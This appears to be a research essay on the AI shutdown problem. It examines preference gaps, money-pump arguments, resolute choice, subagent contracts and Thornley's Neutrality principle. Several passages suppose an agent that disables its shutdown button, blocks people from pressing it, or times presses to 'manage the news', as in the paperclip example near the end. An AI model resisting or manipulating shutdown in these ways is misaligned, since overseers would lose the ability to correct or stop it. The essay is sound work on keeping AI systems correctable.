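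Unequal weights can correct for duplicates, but the weights have to change with the menu. If one short trajectory has a weight of 3 and three long ones each have a weight of 1, the agent picks the short one with probability 1/2. If one of the long trajectories is then removed and the weights stay the same, the agent picks the short one with probability 3/5. Choosing the length first avoids this problem.

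Researchers who train agents to choose at random between lengths also count by length. Thorstad describes their score as the entropy of the distribution over lengths. This is the sum of −p(l) × log₂ p(l) over all available lengths, where p(l) is the probability of length l. The score is highest when every length is equally likely. In the example, choosing uniformly over lengths scores 1, the maximum for two lengths, while choosing uniformly over options scores about 0.81.

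Counting by length still depends on how finely we measure time. Suppose the short trajectory lasts 2 timesteps and the long ones last 5, 6 and 7. There are then four different lengths, so the short one's probability is 1/4 again. If designers made each timestep four times as long, the three long trajectories would all end in the second timestep and count as one length, and the short one's probability would return to 1/2. Designers can at least fix the length of a timestep in advance, whereas the number of options may vary between situations.

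Thorstad's main objection to random choice between lengths is that it makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins for two timesteps but can press a button to run for three more, which gives it time to collect both available coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but an agent that gives both lengths equal chances presses it only half the time, no matter how many extra coins the longer run offers. Defenders of POST can't avoid this loss of usefulness by making the agent favour length when the gain is large enough, because the agent would then have a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

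## Choices made in sequence

Picking at random among undominated options can leave an agent worse off when one choice leads to another. Suppose the agent has job A and may swap it for B. If it does, it may then swap B for A-minus, a job it likes less than A. The agent has a preference gap between A and B, and another between B and A-minus, so maximality, applied to each offer separately, permits it to accept or refuse. If it flips a fair coin each time, it keeps A with probability 1/2 and ends with B or A-minus with probability 1/4 each. If it ends with A-minus, it has a worse job than the one it could have kept by refusing the first swap.

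Philosophers call a series of offers like this a money pump, because whoever makes the offers could charge for them and profit. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences are complete. He admits that this simple pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agent may well stop at B, and so he looks for a pump in which the agent has to pay.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

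The argument starts by deriving a rule of caution from the simple pump. It assumes that the agent knows in advance which offers are coming, and it has four premises:

- Ending with A-minus by swapping twice, when the agent could have kept A, is irrational.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational, but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
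- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

The first two premises imply that one of the two swaps is irrational. Separability implies that it isn't the second, because only B and A-minus remain by then and the agent has no preference between them. So the first swap is irrational, and the last premise implies that this holds even if the agent would go on to keep B. The agent should therefore refuse any swap that leads to a choice between a worse version of what it has now and something it doesn't prefer to that version.

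This rule protects the agent from the simple pump but exposes it to a longer one. The longer pump also uses B-minus and a new job, A-double-minus, which scores one point less than A-minus on both pay and free time. The agent starts with A and faces up to four offers.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with A-minus | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Ends with A-double-minus | Goes to offer 3 |
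| 3 | Ends with B | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | Ends with B-minus | Keeps A |

The agent works backward from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, it has a gap between A and B-minus, so it might choose either.
2. At offer 3, refusing could lead to B-minus, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to B. Caution therefore requires it to accept B.
3. At offer 2, it is in effect choosing between A-double-minus and B. It has a gap between them, so it might choose either.
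4. At offer 1, refusing could lead to A-double-minus, which is worse than A-minus, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to A-minus. Caution requires it to accept A-minus.

The agent ends with A-minus, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson adds the premises that being exploited in this way is irrational, and that preferences are irrational if there is any possible situation in which they force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. He also assumes that if a gap survives when one option is made worse, it also survives some worsening of the other, as the gaps between the job offers do. If the gaps are robust enough, he can extend the series backward until the agent pays a ruinous sum to avoid the later offers.

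The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has challenged the premise that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. His example has the same structure as the job offers. The utility function for free time ranks B above A, and the one for pay ranks A-minus above B. Swapping A for B and then B for A-minus is therefore best at each step under some admissible utility function, but making both swaps is worse than keeping A under all of them. Gustafsson replies that if every choice is rational when the agent makes it, nothing steers the agent away from the irrational sequence at any moment. An agent that remembers its earlier choices can use that memory to avoid the sequence, but only by giving up separability.

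If we define preference by behaviour, as Thornley does, the argument needs no premise about caution or rationality. It needs only separability, the premise that an agent's later choices depend only on what is still available. Under this definition, an agent with a gap between B and A-minus chooses between them at random. Gustafsson describes a pump in which the agent's first choice leads either to a choice between A-minus and B or to one between A and B-minus. If its later choices are separable, it will sometimes end up with a worse version of a job it could have had, whichever first choice it makes. This happens half the time if it picks each option with equal probability. A behavioural agent that keeps its gaps and avoids such losses must therefore let its past affect its choices.

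### Letting the past matter

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. He also separates the claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the claim that advanced artificial agents will have them. An agent can violate separability in several ways, whether or not philosophers would call the agent rational.

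One way is inertia, or status quo maintenance. The economist Michael Mandler defends it on the basis that an agent's rationality is judged by where its choices lead. An agent that holds A refuses to swap it for B, and an agent that holds B refuses to swap it for A-minus, so neither loses anything. But the agent's choice between two jobs now depends on which one it has. An inert agent can also miss gains. Suppose it holds A-minus and can swap it for B, then B for A. It refuses the first swap and keeps A-minus, although making both swaps would have given it A, which it prefers.

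Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule requires memory instead of a status quo. The agent may swap A for B, but must then refuse A-minus. If it had never had the chance to keep A, it could have chosen A-minus over B. An observer who sees only the later choice can't tell whether the agent prefers B or is following the rule. The rule can also forbid every available option. Suppose the agent turns down A and B to take C, and the employer then unexpectedly withdraws C and offers only A-minus and B-minus. Each is worse than a job the agent turned down, so the agent needs a further rule for such cases.

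Unlike those two policies, resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in 1990, makes the agent look ahead. The agent compares complete plans at the start, picks one and keeps to it. In the simple pump, the plans lead to A, B or A-minus, and maximality rules out the plan that leads to A-minus. If the agent plans to end with B, it makes the first swap and refuses the second.

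Gustafsson objects that having adopted a plan is no reason to keep to it. Once the agent has given up A, the chance to keep A is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect its choice between B and A-minus. Some forms of resolute choice require an agent to act against its current preferences, but an agent with preference gaps needs only a mild form, in which it follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson concedes that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required this, but he denies that it does. Suppose an agent in the longer pump plans to keep A and reaches offer 4. It never preferred that plan to the one that ends with B-minus, and its only reason for ruling out B-minus was that B was available, which is no longer true at offer 4.

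Thornley answers that it matters little whether resolute choice is irrational in this sense, because designers only need it to be possible. If they can train an agent to make plans and keep to them, money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences. This is a good answer to the claim that competent agents can't have preference gaps, but designers still have to produce an agent that keeps to its plans.

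### Comparing whole plans or working backward

How much resolve an agent needs depends on its choice rule. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) compares two ways an agent with one utility function and a set of probability distributions can select plans. A resolute agent compares all complete plans at the start. An agent that works backward starts with the last decisions, keeps only the continuations that its rule permits there, and builds plans for the earlier decisions from them.

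Under maximality and E-admissibility, working backward selects the same plans as comparing all plans at the start. In the simple pump, an agent working backward keeps both B and A-minus at the second offer, then eliminates A-minus when it compares them with A at the first offer. Comparing all three outcomes at the start also leaves A and B. When a problem involves no chance events, this agreement is path independence.

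However, an agent that reaches the second offer and considers it afresh will still find A-minus permissible. Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, note that for these two rules the mismatch goes only one way. A choice that the full comparison excludes may look permissible when the agent reaches it, but a permitted plan never includes a choice that the agent would reject on arrival. The agent can therefore carry out its plan without making any choice that its rule forbids at that point. It only has to refrain from some choices that the rule would permit.

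Maximin can require much more resolve. The following example simplifies one that Kikuti and colleagues adapt from Seidenfeld. An event has a chance of between 25% and 75%, and a fair coin is tossed independently of it. The agent can take a sure 4, or a bet that pays 10 if the coin lands heads and the event happens, or if the coin lands tails and the event doesn't happen. The agent pays 4 to choose before the toss, or 3.5 to choose after it.

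| Plan | Lowest expected value after the fee |
|---|---|
| Take the bet before the toss | 1 |
| Wait, then take the bet however the coin lands | 1.5 |
| Wait, then take the sure 4 however the coin lands | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of exactly 5, whatever the chance of the event. After the toss, it could be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5, so maximin selects the sure 4. An agent that works backward predicts this, values waiting at only 0.5, and pays the higher fee to choose before the toss. It therefore misses the plan that maximin would select from the whole list. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, show that working backward with maximin may find none of the maximin plans. Maximality avoids this problem because it permits both the bet and the sure 4 after the toss, so the best plan in the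 table is still available when the agent compares it with the others.

Interval dominance can permit an inferior plan when the agent compares whole plans. Suppose there is an even chance that the agent will get to choose between a sure 1 and a sure 2. Otherwise it gets a gamble with an expected value anywhere between 0 and 10. If the agent gets the choice, interval dominance rejects the sure 1. But a plan to take 1 is worth between 0.5 and 5.5, and a plan to take 2 is worth between 1 and 6. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both plans, although the first is worse by 0.5 under every distribution. Kikuti and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in a similar example. Working backward rules out the worse plan here, and Huntley and Troffaes conclude that the method can still be useful with interval dominance. In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive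 form equivalence* (2011), they identify properties that a rule must have for working backward to always find the same plans as comparing whole plans.

Kikuti and colleagues prefer working backward because an agent with limited resources can't list every plan. If a chance event can lead to any of three decisions, each with two permitted continuations, the agent has eight combinations to consider, and further decisions multiply that number. This is a practical problem for resolute choice. Maximality reduces the problem somewhat, because the agent can discard dominated continuations as it goes without losing any permitted plan.

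### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, combines looking ahead with memory in a single rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each decision, the agent does the following:

1. It lists the plans still available and works out where each one leads.
2. It keeps those that strong maximality permits. If its preferences are transitive, these are the undominated ones.
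3. Among these, it discards any plan that a better alternative had already ruled out at an earlier decision.
4. It picks any remaining plan, takes the next step, and repeats the procedure at the next decision.

In the simple pump, the agent starts with A, B and A-minus as options and rules out A-minus in favour of A. If it swaps A for B, then B and A-minus are both undominated at the second offer, but the agent keeps B because it has already ruled out A-minus. In the longer pump, the agent refuses the first two offers. It then either accepts B or refuses twice more and keeps A, because it has already ruled out B-minus in favour of B. In step 3, the agent chooses only among options that its current preferences permit, so the rule never makes it act against them. The rule escapes Gustafsson's argument by violating separability.

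Petersen proves several results about agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent, a weaker condition than transitivity. One is that strong maximality never compels such an agent to accept a sure loss when there is no uncertainty, even if the agent doesn't look ahead. This is compatible with Gustafsson's longer pump, where the rule of caution compels the agent to accept the loss.

If there is no uncertainty, an agent can avoid losses that its preferences merely permit by replanning at every decision with Dynamic Strong Maximality. It can then reach all the outcomes that strong maximality permits at the start, and no others, so it never ends up with something worse than another outcome it could have reached. A corresponding result holds under uncertainty, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

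An agent that works backward doesn't need this proviso. When several continuations tie, it solves a separate version of the problem for each and then compares the solutions. Petersen shows that this procedure can still lead to a dominated outcome if the agent uses ordinary strong maximality, but not if it uses Dynamic Strong Maximality. He assumes precise probabilities, so the results cover only gaps that come from several utility functions.

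### Whether planning makes the gaps disappear

An agent with preference gaps might avoid every money pump by behaving as if it had no gaps. Petersen calls this trammelling. As the agent plans ahead or makes more choices, the set of options it may choose could shrink until it acts like an agent with complete preferences.

Petersen's answer depends on what the agent knows about the choices ahead. He argues that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows their structure, including any chance events. In the simple pump, an agent that swaps A for B will predictably refuse A-minus, but it was free to choose A or B at the start, and refusing A-minus is part of the plan it picked. He acknowledges that this is a conceptual argument, not a formal result.

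He proves results for agents that discover choices they hadn't considered, as long as there are no chance events. Trammelling can occur only if these choices offer new outcomes. Suppose the agent gives up A for B, believing this is its last choice, and then learns that it can swap B for A-minus. To avoid ending with something worse than A, it has to keep B, despite its preference gap between B and A-minus.

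Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. Suppose preferences are transitive and the options fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups. Then the agent always stays free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups. The job offers form three groups (A and A-minus, B on its own, and C and D), and the agent stays free to choose among A, B and C. The theorem doesn't apply if we add a dreadful job that is worse than both A and B, because the agent can compare it with each of them but can't compare A with B. POST avoids this problem, since it allows no preferences between trajectories of different lengths. If the agent can compare all trajectories of the same length, each length forms a group, and the agent stays free to choose among the best trajectories of each length.

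John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that subagents would make contracts that remove preference gaps. Wentworth also objects that Petersen defines trammelling too narrowly. He argues that an agent could freely pick a plan in which its shutdown button is pressed or one in which it isn't, then act to ensure that the plan succeeds, even against its operators. In his view, the rule merely moves all the trammelling to the first moment. Petersen replies that if several plans are permissible at the start, the agent doesn't mind shifting probability between them, which is what Thornley's proposal needs from the gaps. He agrees that this isn't enough to make an agent allow shutdown, and relies on Thornley's other conditions for that. Wentworth is therefore right that Dynamic Strong Maximality alone doesn't ensure that an agent allows shutdown, but Petersen doesn't claim that it does.

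Thornley concedes more than Petersen does. He accepts that we can describe a resolute agent as having completed its preferences whenever it avoids dominated outcomes. In the simple pump, the agent acts as if it were indifferent between A and B and preferred both to A-minus. But this description applies to only one series of choices at a time. In a new problem that offers only A-minus and B, the same agent may choose either.

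Thornley thinks this kind of completion is harmless because it only turns gaps into preferences and doesn't reverse existing preferences. His proposal also trains agents to satisfy timestep dominance, which means they prefer one option to another if it is at least as good given every trajectory-length and better given some. If resisting shutdown always uses up resources, the agent already prefers not to resist, and filling gaps won't change that. Planning could undermine this preference only if the agent first treated some trajectories as impossible and later treated them as possible, which Thornley doesn't expect competent agents to do.

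## A committee of subagents with a veto

Wentworth's doubts about preference gaps come from picturing the agent as a committee. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he describes an agent that likes both pepperoni and mushrooms on its pizza. It prefers either topping to plain cheese, and both to either alone, but it won't trade either topping for the other. No single utility function can represent these preferences, but a committee of two can. Each member cares about a different topping and ignores the other one, and the agent changes its pizza only if neither member objects.

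The members are called subagents, and each has complete preferences. For the job offers, a pay member could score jobs by u1 and a time member by u2. The committee's preferences follow the same unanimity definition as before, but the model now treats each utility function as a party with its own interests. The model can describe a machine's choices even if the machine has no separate minds inside it. But parties with interests can bargain, and this creates problems.

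### How many members the committee needs

If an agent's preferences over finitely many options are transitive, some committee reproduces them. For each pair of options, X and Y, with a gap between them, we add two members whose complete rankings respect all the agent's preferences. One ranks X above Y, and the other ranks Y above X. Both rankings exist because the agent prefers neither option to the other. The members all agree wherever the agent has a preference, and at least two of them disagree wherever it has a gap.

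This committee is usually much larger than necessary. The smallest number of rankings needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. It is 1 for complete preferences without ties. It is 2 for the five job offers, because the rankings by pay and by free time are enough, even though the agent also admits every average of the two.

Some preferences need more members. Suppose olives are also available, and the agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has all the same toppings and at least one more. There is a gap between pepperoni alone and mushrooms with olives, so some member must rank pepperoni alone higher. Similarly, some member must rank mushrooms alone above pepperoni with olives. One member can't do both, because its ranking would go round in a circle:

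- pepperoni above mushrooms with olives
- mushrooms with olives at least as high as mushrooms
- mushrooms above pepperoni with olives
- pepperoni with olives at least as high as pepperoni

The same reasoning applies to olives alone, so the committee needs three members. With infinitely many options, it may need infinitely many.

A committee needs only two members to produce POST, provided the agent can compare any two trajectories of the same length. The two members agree on how to rank trajectories of the same length, but one ranks every longer trajectory above every shorter one, and the other does the reverse.

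| Trajectory | Long-run member's rank | Short-run member's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Long, 5 coins | 1 | 3 |
| Long, 2 coins | 2 | 4 |
| Short, 3 coins | 3 | 1 |
| Short, 1 coin | 4 | 2 |

The members agree about each pair of the same length and disagree about every other pair. Adding more lengths doesn't change this.

Two members are not enough for lotteries, however. Suppose the long-run member scores a trajectory at its coins plus 10 times its length, and the short-run member at its coins minus 10 times its length. Both prefer a lottery with 5 coins and an even chance of length 1 or length 3 to a certain length of 2 with 4 coins, because the average length is the same and the lottery has more coins. Thornley rules this out when he extends POST to lotteries, since he allows preferences only between lotteries with the same possible lengths. Different scores wouldn't help. With three lengths,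 one member is always indifferent between one of them and some lottery over the other two. If the other member has a preference, so does the committee. If both are indifferent, adding a coin to one option makes the committee prefer it.

### Two ways to run the committee

The members' rankings determine what the agent prefers, but not what it does when the members disagree. Maximality permits any option that no alternative beats unanimously. A veto rule lets any member block a move away from the status quo. The two rules are easy to confuse because both rely on unanimity.

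Suppose all four trajectories in the table are available. Maximality permits the long run with 5 coins and the short run with 3, whatever the agent was already on course for. Under the veto, an agent on course for the long run with 2 coins moves to the long run with 5, and an agent on course for the short run with 1 coin moves to the short run with 3, so neither changes the length of its run.

Wentworth has the veto in mind in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, where he says that an agent lacks a preference between two outcomes if it won't give up either to get the other. He chose this reading partly because it suits systems whose choices depend on their history. A market, for example, may accept or refuse the same trade depending on which participants are rich, and they won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth. Thornley instead takes a lack of preference to mean choosing at random,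 so the two sometimes talk past each other.

The veto looks promising for shutdown, because an agent that won't trade in either direction won't give anything up to have its button pressed or left alone. But this depends on what counts as the status quo. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that an agent that starts with the button unpressed will steer towards the best outcome in which it stays unpressed, even if that means stopping people from pressing it. If the status quo is that the agent keeps running, the long-run member can veto shutdown. If the status quo is whatever would happen without the agent's interference, including someone pressing the button, the short-run member can veto any attempt to prevent the press.

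### A contract between the members

A committee with vetoes can miss gains that all its members want. The researcher Nate Soares illustrates this in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. In one trade, Alice would lose a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. In another, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would be a pepper better off.

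They don't even need to pay each other. Suppose they know that a coin flip will decide between two offers, one that gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and one that does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes up, each gains almost $500,000 on average.

Wentworth and Lorell used this idea against preference gaps in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), and Wentworth restates the argument in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. To apply it to the job offers, suppose there is a 40% chance that the agent will hold A-minus and be offered B, and a 60% chance that it will hold B and be offered A. The agent refuses both swaps because the pay member vetoes the first and the time member vetoes the second. But the members could sign a contract in advance to swap A-minus for B every time, and B for A two-thirds of the time.

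| | Chance of A | Chance of A-minus | Chance of B | Expected pay score | Expected free-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 40% | 60% | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Contract | 40% | 0% | 60% | 4 | 6 |

The chance of B is the same in both rows, but A has replaced A-minus, so both members gain.

The agent now acts as if it had complete preferences. It behaves like someone who gives pay and free time equal weight, is indifferent between A and B (worth 5 each), and prefers both to A-minus (worth 4). Because contracts can use chance, the menu of contracts is convex, so any contract that can't be improved for both members is best under some weighted average of their utilities. A committee that signs such a contract to cover all its future choices acts like a single agent with that weighted average as its utility function.

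In the shutdown case, the button is pressed in outcome B but not in A or A-minus. The contract leaves the overall chance of a press at 60%, but the agent now presses the button when things are going badly and prevents a press when things could go well. As a commenter on Wentworth's post points out, people want to decide when the button is pressed, so balancing unwanted presses against blocked ones doesn't help them.

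### What the contract depends on

The members have to sign before they know which swap will be offered, because once the agent holds A-minus, the pay member would lose 9 points and gain nothing from swapping it for B. An agent that doesn't see the offers coming therefore keeps its gaps, but a safety measure shouldn't work only on agents without foresight. Defenders of gaps also rely on foresight. When Thornley shows in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can avoid money pumps without acting against its preferences, he assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from them.

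The contract must also be binding, or the member that loses from a swap will block it. Soares accepts that many real systems can't make such agreements, giving the pancreas and the thalamus as an example. But for a single artificial agent, keeping a contract only means sticking to a plan. Thornley's answer to money pumps requires agents to be able to do that, so he can't easily deny that they could keep the contract.

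The odds matter more, because the contract above benefits both members only if the chance of starting with A-minus is between about 38% and 43%. If the chance is 10%, the time member's expected score falls from 8.9 to 4. The range is narrow because A is only slightly better than A-minus, and a larger difference would widen it. If similar offers kept coming, the agent could manage without knowing the odds by keeping a tally and swapping B for A only as often as it had swapped A-minus for B.

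The members also have to agree on how to divide the gain. If the agent always swaps A-minus for B, it can swap B for A anywhere from 60% to about 73% of the time without leaving either member worse off than before. The time member wants the lowest figure and the pay member the highest. Soares says that utility functions alone can't settle this, and that the members need a shared idea of fairness. He suggests giving each member a result halfway between its best and worst deals. This rule doesn't depend on the units of utility, and here it gives a figure of two-thirds.

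The contract turns a 40% chance of A-minus into a 40% chance of A and changes nothing else, so any agent that respects stochastic dominance prefers it, whether or not the agent is made up of members that maximise expected utility. The argument does require an agent that cares only about the overall chance of each outcome. An agent that compared the results case by case would be comparing A-minus with B, or B with A, and would find only preference gaps, as in opaque sweetening, so it could refuse the contract.

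Wentworth seems to want an agent of this kind. He suggests that the agent shouldn't cause switches between pressed and unpressed outcomes, even if their relative frequencies stay the same. But Francis and Gustafsson's argument against state-by-state comparison applies to such an agent.

### The replies

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen says that Wentworth and Lorell's agent gets into difficulty only because it looks one step ahead, treats some option as the default, and leaves the default only for something it prefers. His own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, avoids dominated plans without completing the agent's preferences. He adds that a group of subagents is not the same as a single agent with preference gaps. Wentworth thinks a single agent would commit to the same swaps, but says he hasn't worked through the mathematics.

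Wentworth proposed testing Petersen's rule on a case like the job contract. If swapping is free and the agent compares plans by expected utility on both functions, the rule forbids the plan of never swapping, because the contract is better on both. Under every plan the rule permits, the agent makes at least one of the two swaps with certainty. If neither swap were certain, the agent could raise the chance of swapping A-minus for B by three percentage points and the chance of swapping B for A by two, and do better on both functions.

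Petersen is right that the gaps remain, since the permitted plans include one that always ends in B and one that never does. But Wentworth's worry still applies, because he wants an agent that leaves the button alone and none of the permitted plans does that.

Thornley's reply, in the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, depends on swaps not being free. If interfering with the button uses resources, the contract makes the outcomes in which the button is pressed slightly worse. The contract is then no longer at least as good as never swapping given every trajectory-length, so timestep dominance doesn't require the agent to prefer it (although two members that compare only expected utilities might still accept a small loss). If interfering is free, timestep dominance requires the agent to prefer the contract.

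One commenter objects that this lets the agent refuse the contract but doesn't make it refuse. The commenter also doubts that such a strong gap is realistic, since someone torn between A and B would surely trade a coin flip between them for a coin flip between A plus a billion dollars and B minus one dollar. Thornley can answer that POST agents, unlike people, are trained to have gaps that no improvement closes, but the training would then have to produce something quite unlike ordinary indecision.

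In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley lists both difficulties as unfinished work. He describes pressing the button after bad news and keeping it unpressed after good news as "managing the news", and hopes to find a further principle that forbids it. He also concedes that agents have a reason to protect their preferences but apparently none to protect their gaps. He tentatively answers that removing a gap would use resources without improving the agent's results at any given trajectory-length. The contract is a counterexample to the claim about results, because whenever the swaps cost less than the difference between A and A-minus, it improves the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed.

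## Timestep dominance and the argument that agents will allow shutdown

A preference gap between long and short runs doesn't by itself stop an agent from disabling its shutdown button. Thornley rules this out with timestep dominance, which he now calls Neutrality. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he treated it as a second principle for designers to train into agents alongside POST. In his later paper, he derives it in three steps from POST and some conditions on competent choice.

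| Step | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | POST, Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness | The agent has preferences only between lotteries with the same possible lengths |
| 2 | The conclusion of step 1, and a principle against paying to shift probability | Neutrality |
| 3 | Neutrality, Maximality, and the premise that resisting shutdown is costly | The agent never resists shutdown |

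Designers would have to train agents to satisfy POST. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* by penalising agents that keep choosing the same length. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy by default the conditions he adds in the first two steps.

### From trajectories to lotteries

POST concerns trajectories, but in practice an agent chooses between lotteries, because it can't be sure when people will switch it off. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory-lengths. They are different-length if they have no possible length in common, and part-shared-length if they share some but not all of their possible lengths. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of length 1 and a 40% chance of length 2 is same-length with one where those chances are 90% and 10%, but only part-shared-length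 with one that is certain to have length 1.

The first step is meant to show that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries, a condition Thornley calls POSL. Negative Dominance directly rules out preferences between different-length lotteries, because POST allows no preference between any outcome of one and any outcome of the other.

Part-shared-length lotteries are harder. Suppose an agent prefers the more profitable of any two trajectories of the same length. It can have a short trajectory that earns $3 for certain, or a lottery with a two-thirds chance of a short trajectory that earns $2 and a one-third chance of a long one that earns $5. The first option seems preferable, because the agent would probably prefer its result and would never prefer the lottery's. Thornley shows that preferences of this kind can form a cycle. His example has six prospects, each of which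 gives a particular trajectory in each of three equally likely states.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| P2 | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| P3 | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| P4 | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| P5 | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| P6 | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

In two of the three states, each prospect from P1 to P5 gives a better trajectory than the next, and in the third state the two trajectories differ in length. P6 has the same advantage over P1. If being better in two of the three states is enough for a preference, the agent prefers P1 to P2, P2 to P3, and so on up to P6, which it prefers to P1. This cycle violates Acyclicity.

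The agent only needs to lack one of the six preferences to break the cycle. Non-Arbitrariness extends the conclusion to all preferences between part-shared-length lotteries. Under this condition, an agent with any such preference must have a probability threshold below certainty. It must prefer one prospect to another whenever it prefers the first prospect's trajectory in states whose combined probability reaches the threshold, and prefers the second's in no state. Thornley can construct a cycle for any threshold by adding states and trajectories, so the agent cannot have any preferences between part-shared-length lotteries.

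Non-Arbitrariness is the most doubtful of these conditions. Take the committee whose long-run member adds 10 points to a trajectory for each timestep and whose short-run member subtracts 10. Both members prefer a lottery that gives 5 coins and an even chance of length 1 or 3 to one that gives 4 coins and a 25% chance of length 1, a 50% chance of length 2 and a 25% chance of length 3. These lotteries are part-shared-length. The committee's preferences follow a simple rule and never form a cycle, but they violate Non-Arbitrariness because a large enough difference in length in one unlikely state can make the members disagree. Thornley can exclude this committee because it also violates Negative Dominance. As a fallback, he can train agents to satisfy POSL directly, using the same method as for POST.

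### Why the agent doesn't resist at random

If allowing shutdown and resisting it led to trajectories of different lengths, a POST agent would choose between them at random and so would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that competent agents never face such a choice. For example, allowing shutdown might give a 99% chance of stopping at the first timestep and a 1% chance of stopping at the second, and resisting might give the same two outcomes with those chances swapped. Both lengths are possible either way, so these are same-length lotteries, and POSL lets the agent prefer one to the other.

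He argues that competent agents always choose between same-length lotteries. Suppose an agent gave some length a probability of zero after taking a certain action. If it updated its beliefs in the standard way, no later evidence could raise that probability, and the agent would accept a bet in which it would lose everything if that length occurred and gain nothing otherwise.

The agent's safety therefore depends on it never being completely sure that resistance will work. An agent that rounded very small probabilities down to zero might treat early shutdown as impossible once it had disabled the button. Resisting and allowing shutdown would then be part-shared-length lotteries, so the agent would have no preference between them and might do either.

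### Paying to change the odds

The second step uses a principle that Thornley calls "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". He illustrates it with an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to choose which flavour a customer gets for free. The customer has no preference between any of the flavours, and the server offers to bias the wheel towards one for a dollar. Thornley thinks the customer should prefer not to pay.

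More exactly, let X be a lottery over X1 to Xn, and let Y be a lottery over Y1 to Yn, with every probability above zero. Suppose the agent has no preference between any two of X1 to Xn. If each Xi is at least as good as Yi, and at least one is better, the agent prefers X to Y. This holds whatever those probabilities are.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect this of competent agents. First, suppose customers can pick a flavour or spin the wheel on Mondays, but have to spin on Tuesdays. Someone who is willing to leave the flavour to chance on Monday but pays to influence the wheel on Tuesday seems confused. Second, if a robot fetching coffee is given one of two identical cups at random, bribing the barista to favour the right-hand cup wastes the user's money, so training would discourage the bribe.

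These reasons are more convincing when the agent is indifferent, as with identical cups, than when it has a preference gap. Suppose an agent faces a lottery with an even chance of job A or job B, and the lottery is worth 5 for pay and 5 for free time. The agent can raise the chance of B to 90% by giving up one point on each score of whichever job it gets. The lottery would then be worth 0 for pay and 8 for free time. Under the unanimity rule, the agent has a preference gap between giving up the points and keeping them, but Thornley's principle requires it to prefer keeping them. The principle is therefore an additional assumption about how agents handle their gaps, and designers would need to test whether trained agents satisfy it.

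The derivation of Neutrality splits each lottery into parts by trajectory-length. Suppose X and Y are same-length lotteries, and X is at least as good as Y given every possible length and better given some. By POSL, the agent has no preference between the parts of X that have different lengths. The principle against costly shifts then implies that the agent prefers X, however likely each length is. The 2024 version instead compared expected total utility given shutdown at each timestep. Thornley also mentions an unpublished derivation by Petersen, which groups trajectories that the agent can compare and applies the same kind of dominance to the groups. That is close to assuming Neutrality, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts Neutrality.

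### The paperclip case

Suppose designers make an agent neutral but fail to give it the goals they wanted, and it cares only about making paperclips. People want to switch it off. It can allow this or use resources to resist, in which case it makes one fewer paperclip at the first timestep.

| Option | Clips if shutdown is early | Chance of early shutdown | Clips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected clips |
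|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 90% | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 10% | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips chooses Resist. A neutral agent chooses Allow, because Allow gives one more paperclip than Resist whether shutdown comes early or late. Resist makes late shutdown more likely, but a neutral agent doesn't count that in favour of Resist.

To extend this result to other cases, Thornley assumes that for every available way of resisting shutdown, there is an available way of allowing it that has the same possible lengths, is at least as good given each length, and is better given at least one. For menus of more than two options, he uses his Maximality condition, under which the agent rejects dominated lotteries and chooses at random among the rest.

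Neutrality implies that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that the agent prefers. Maximality therefore rules out every way of resisting. A parallel argument shows that the agent won't try to cause its own shutdown when doing so is costly.

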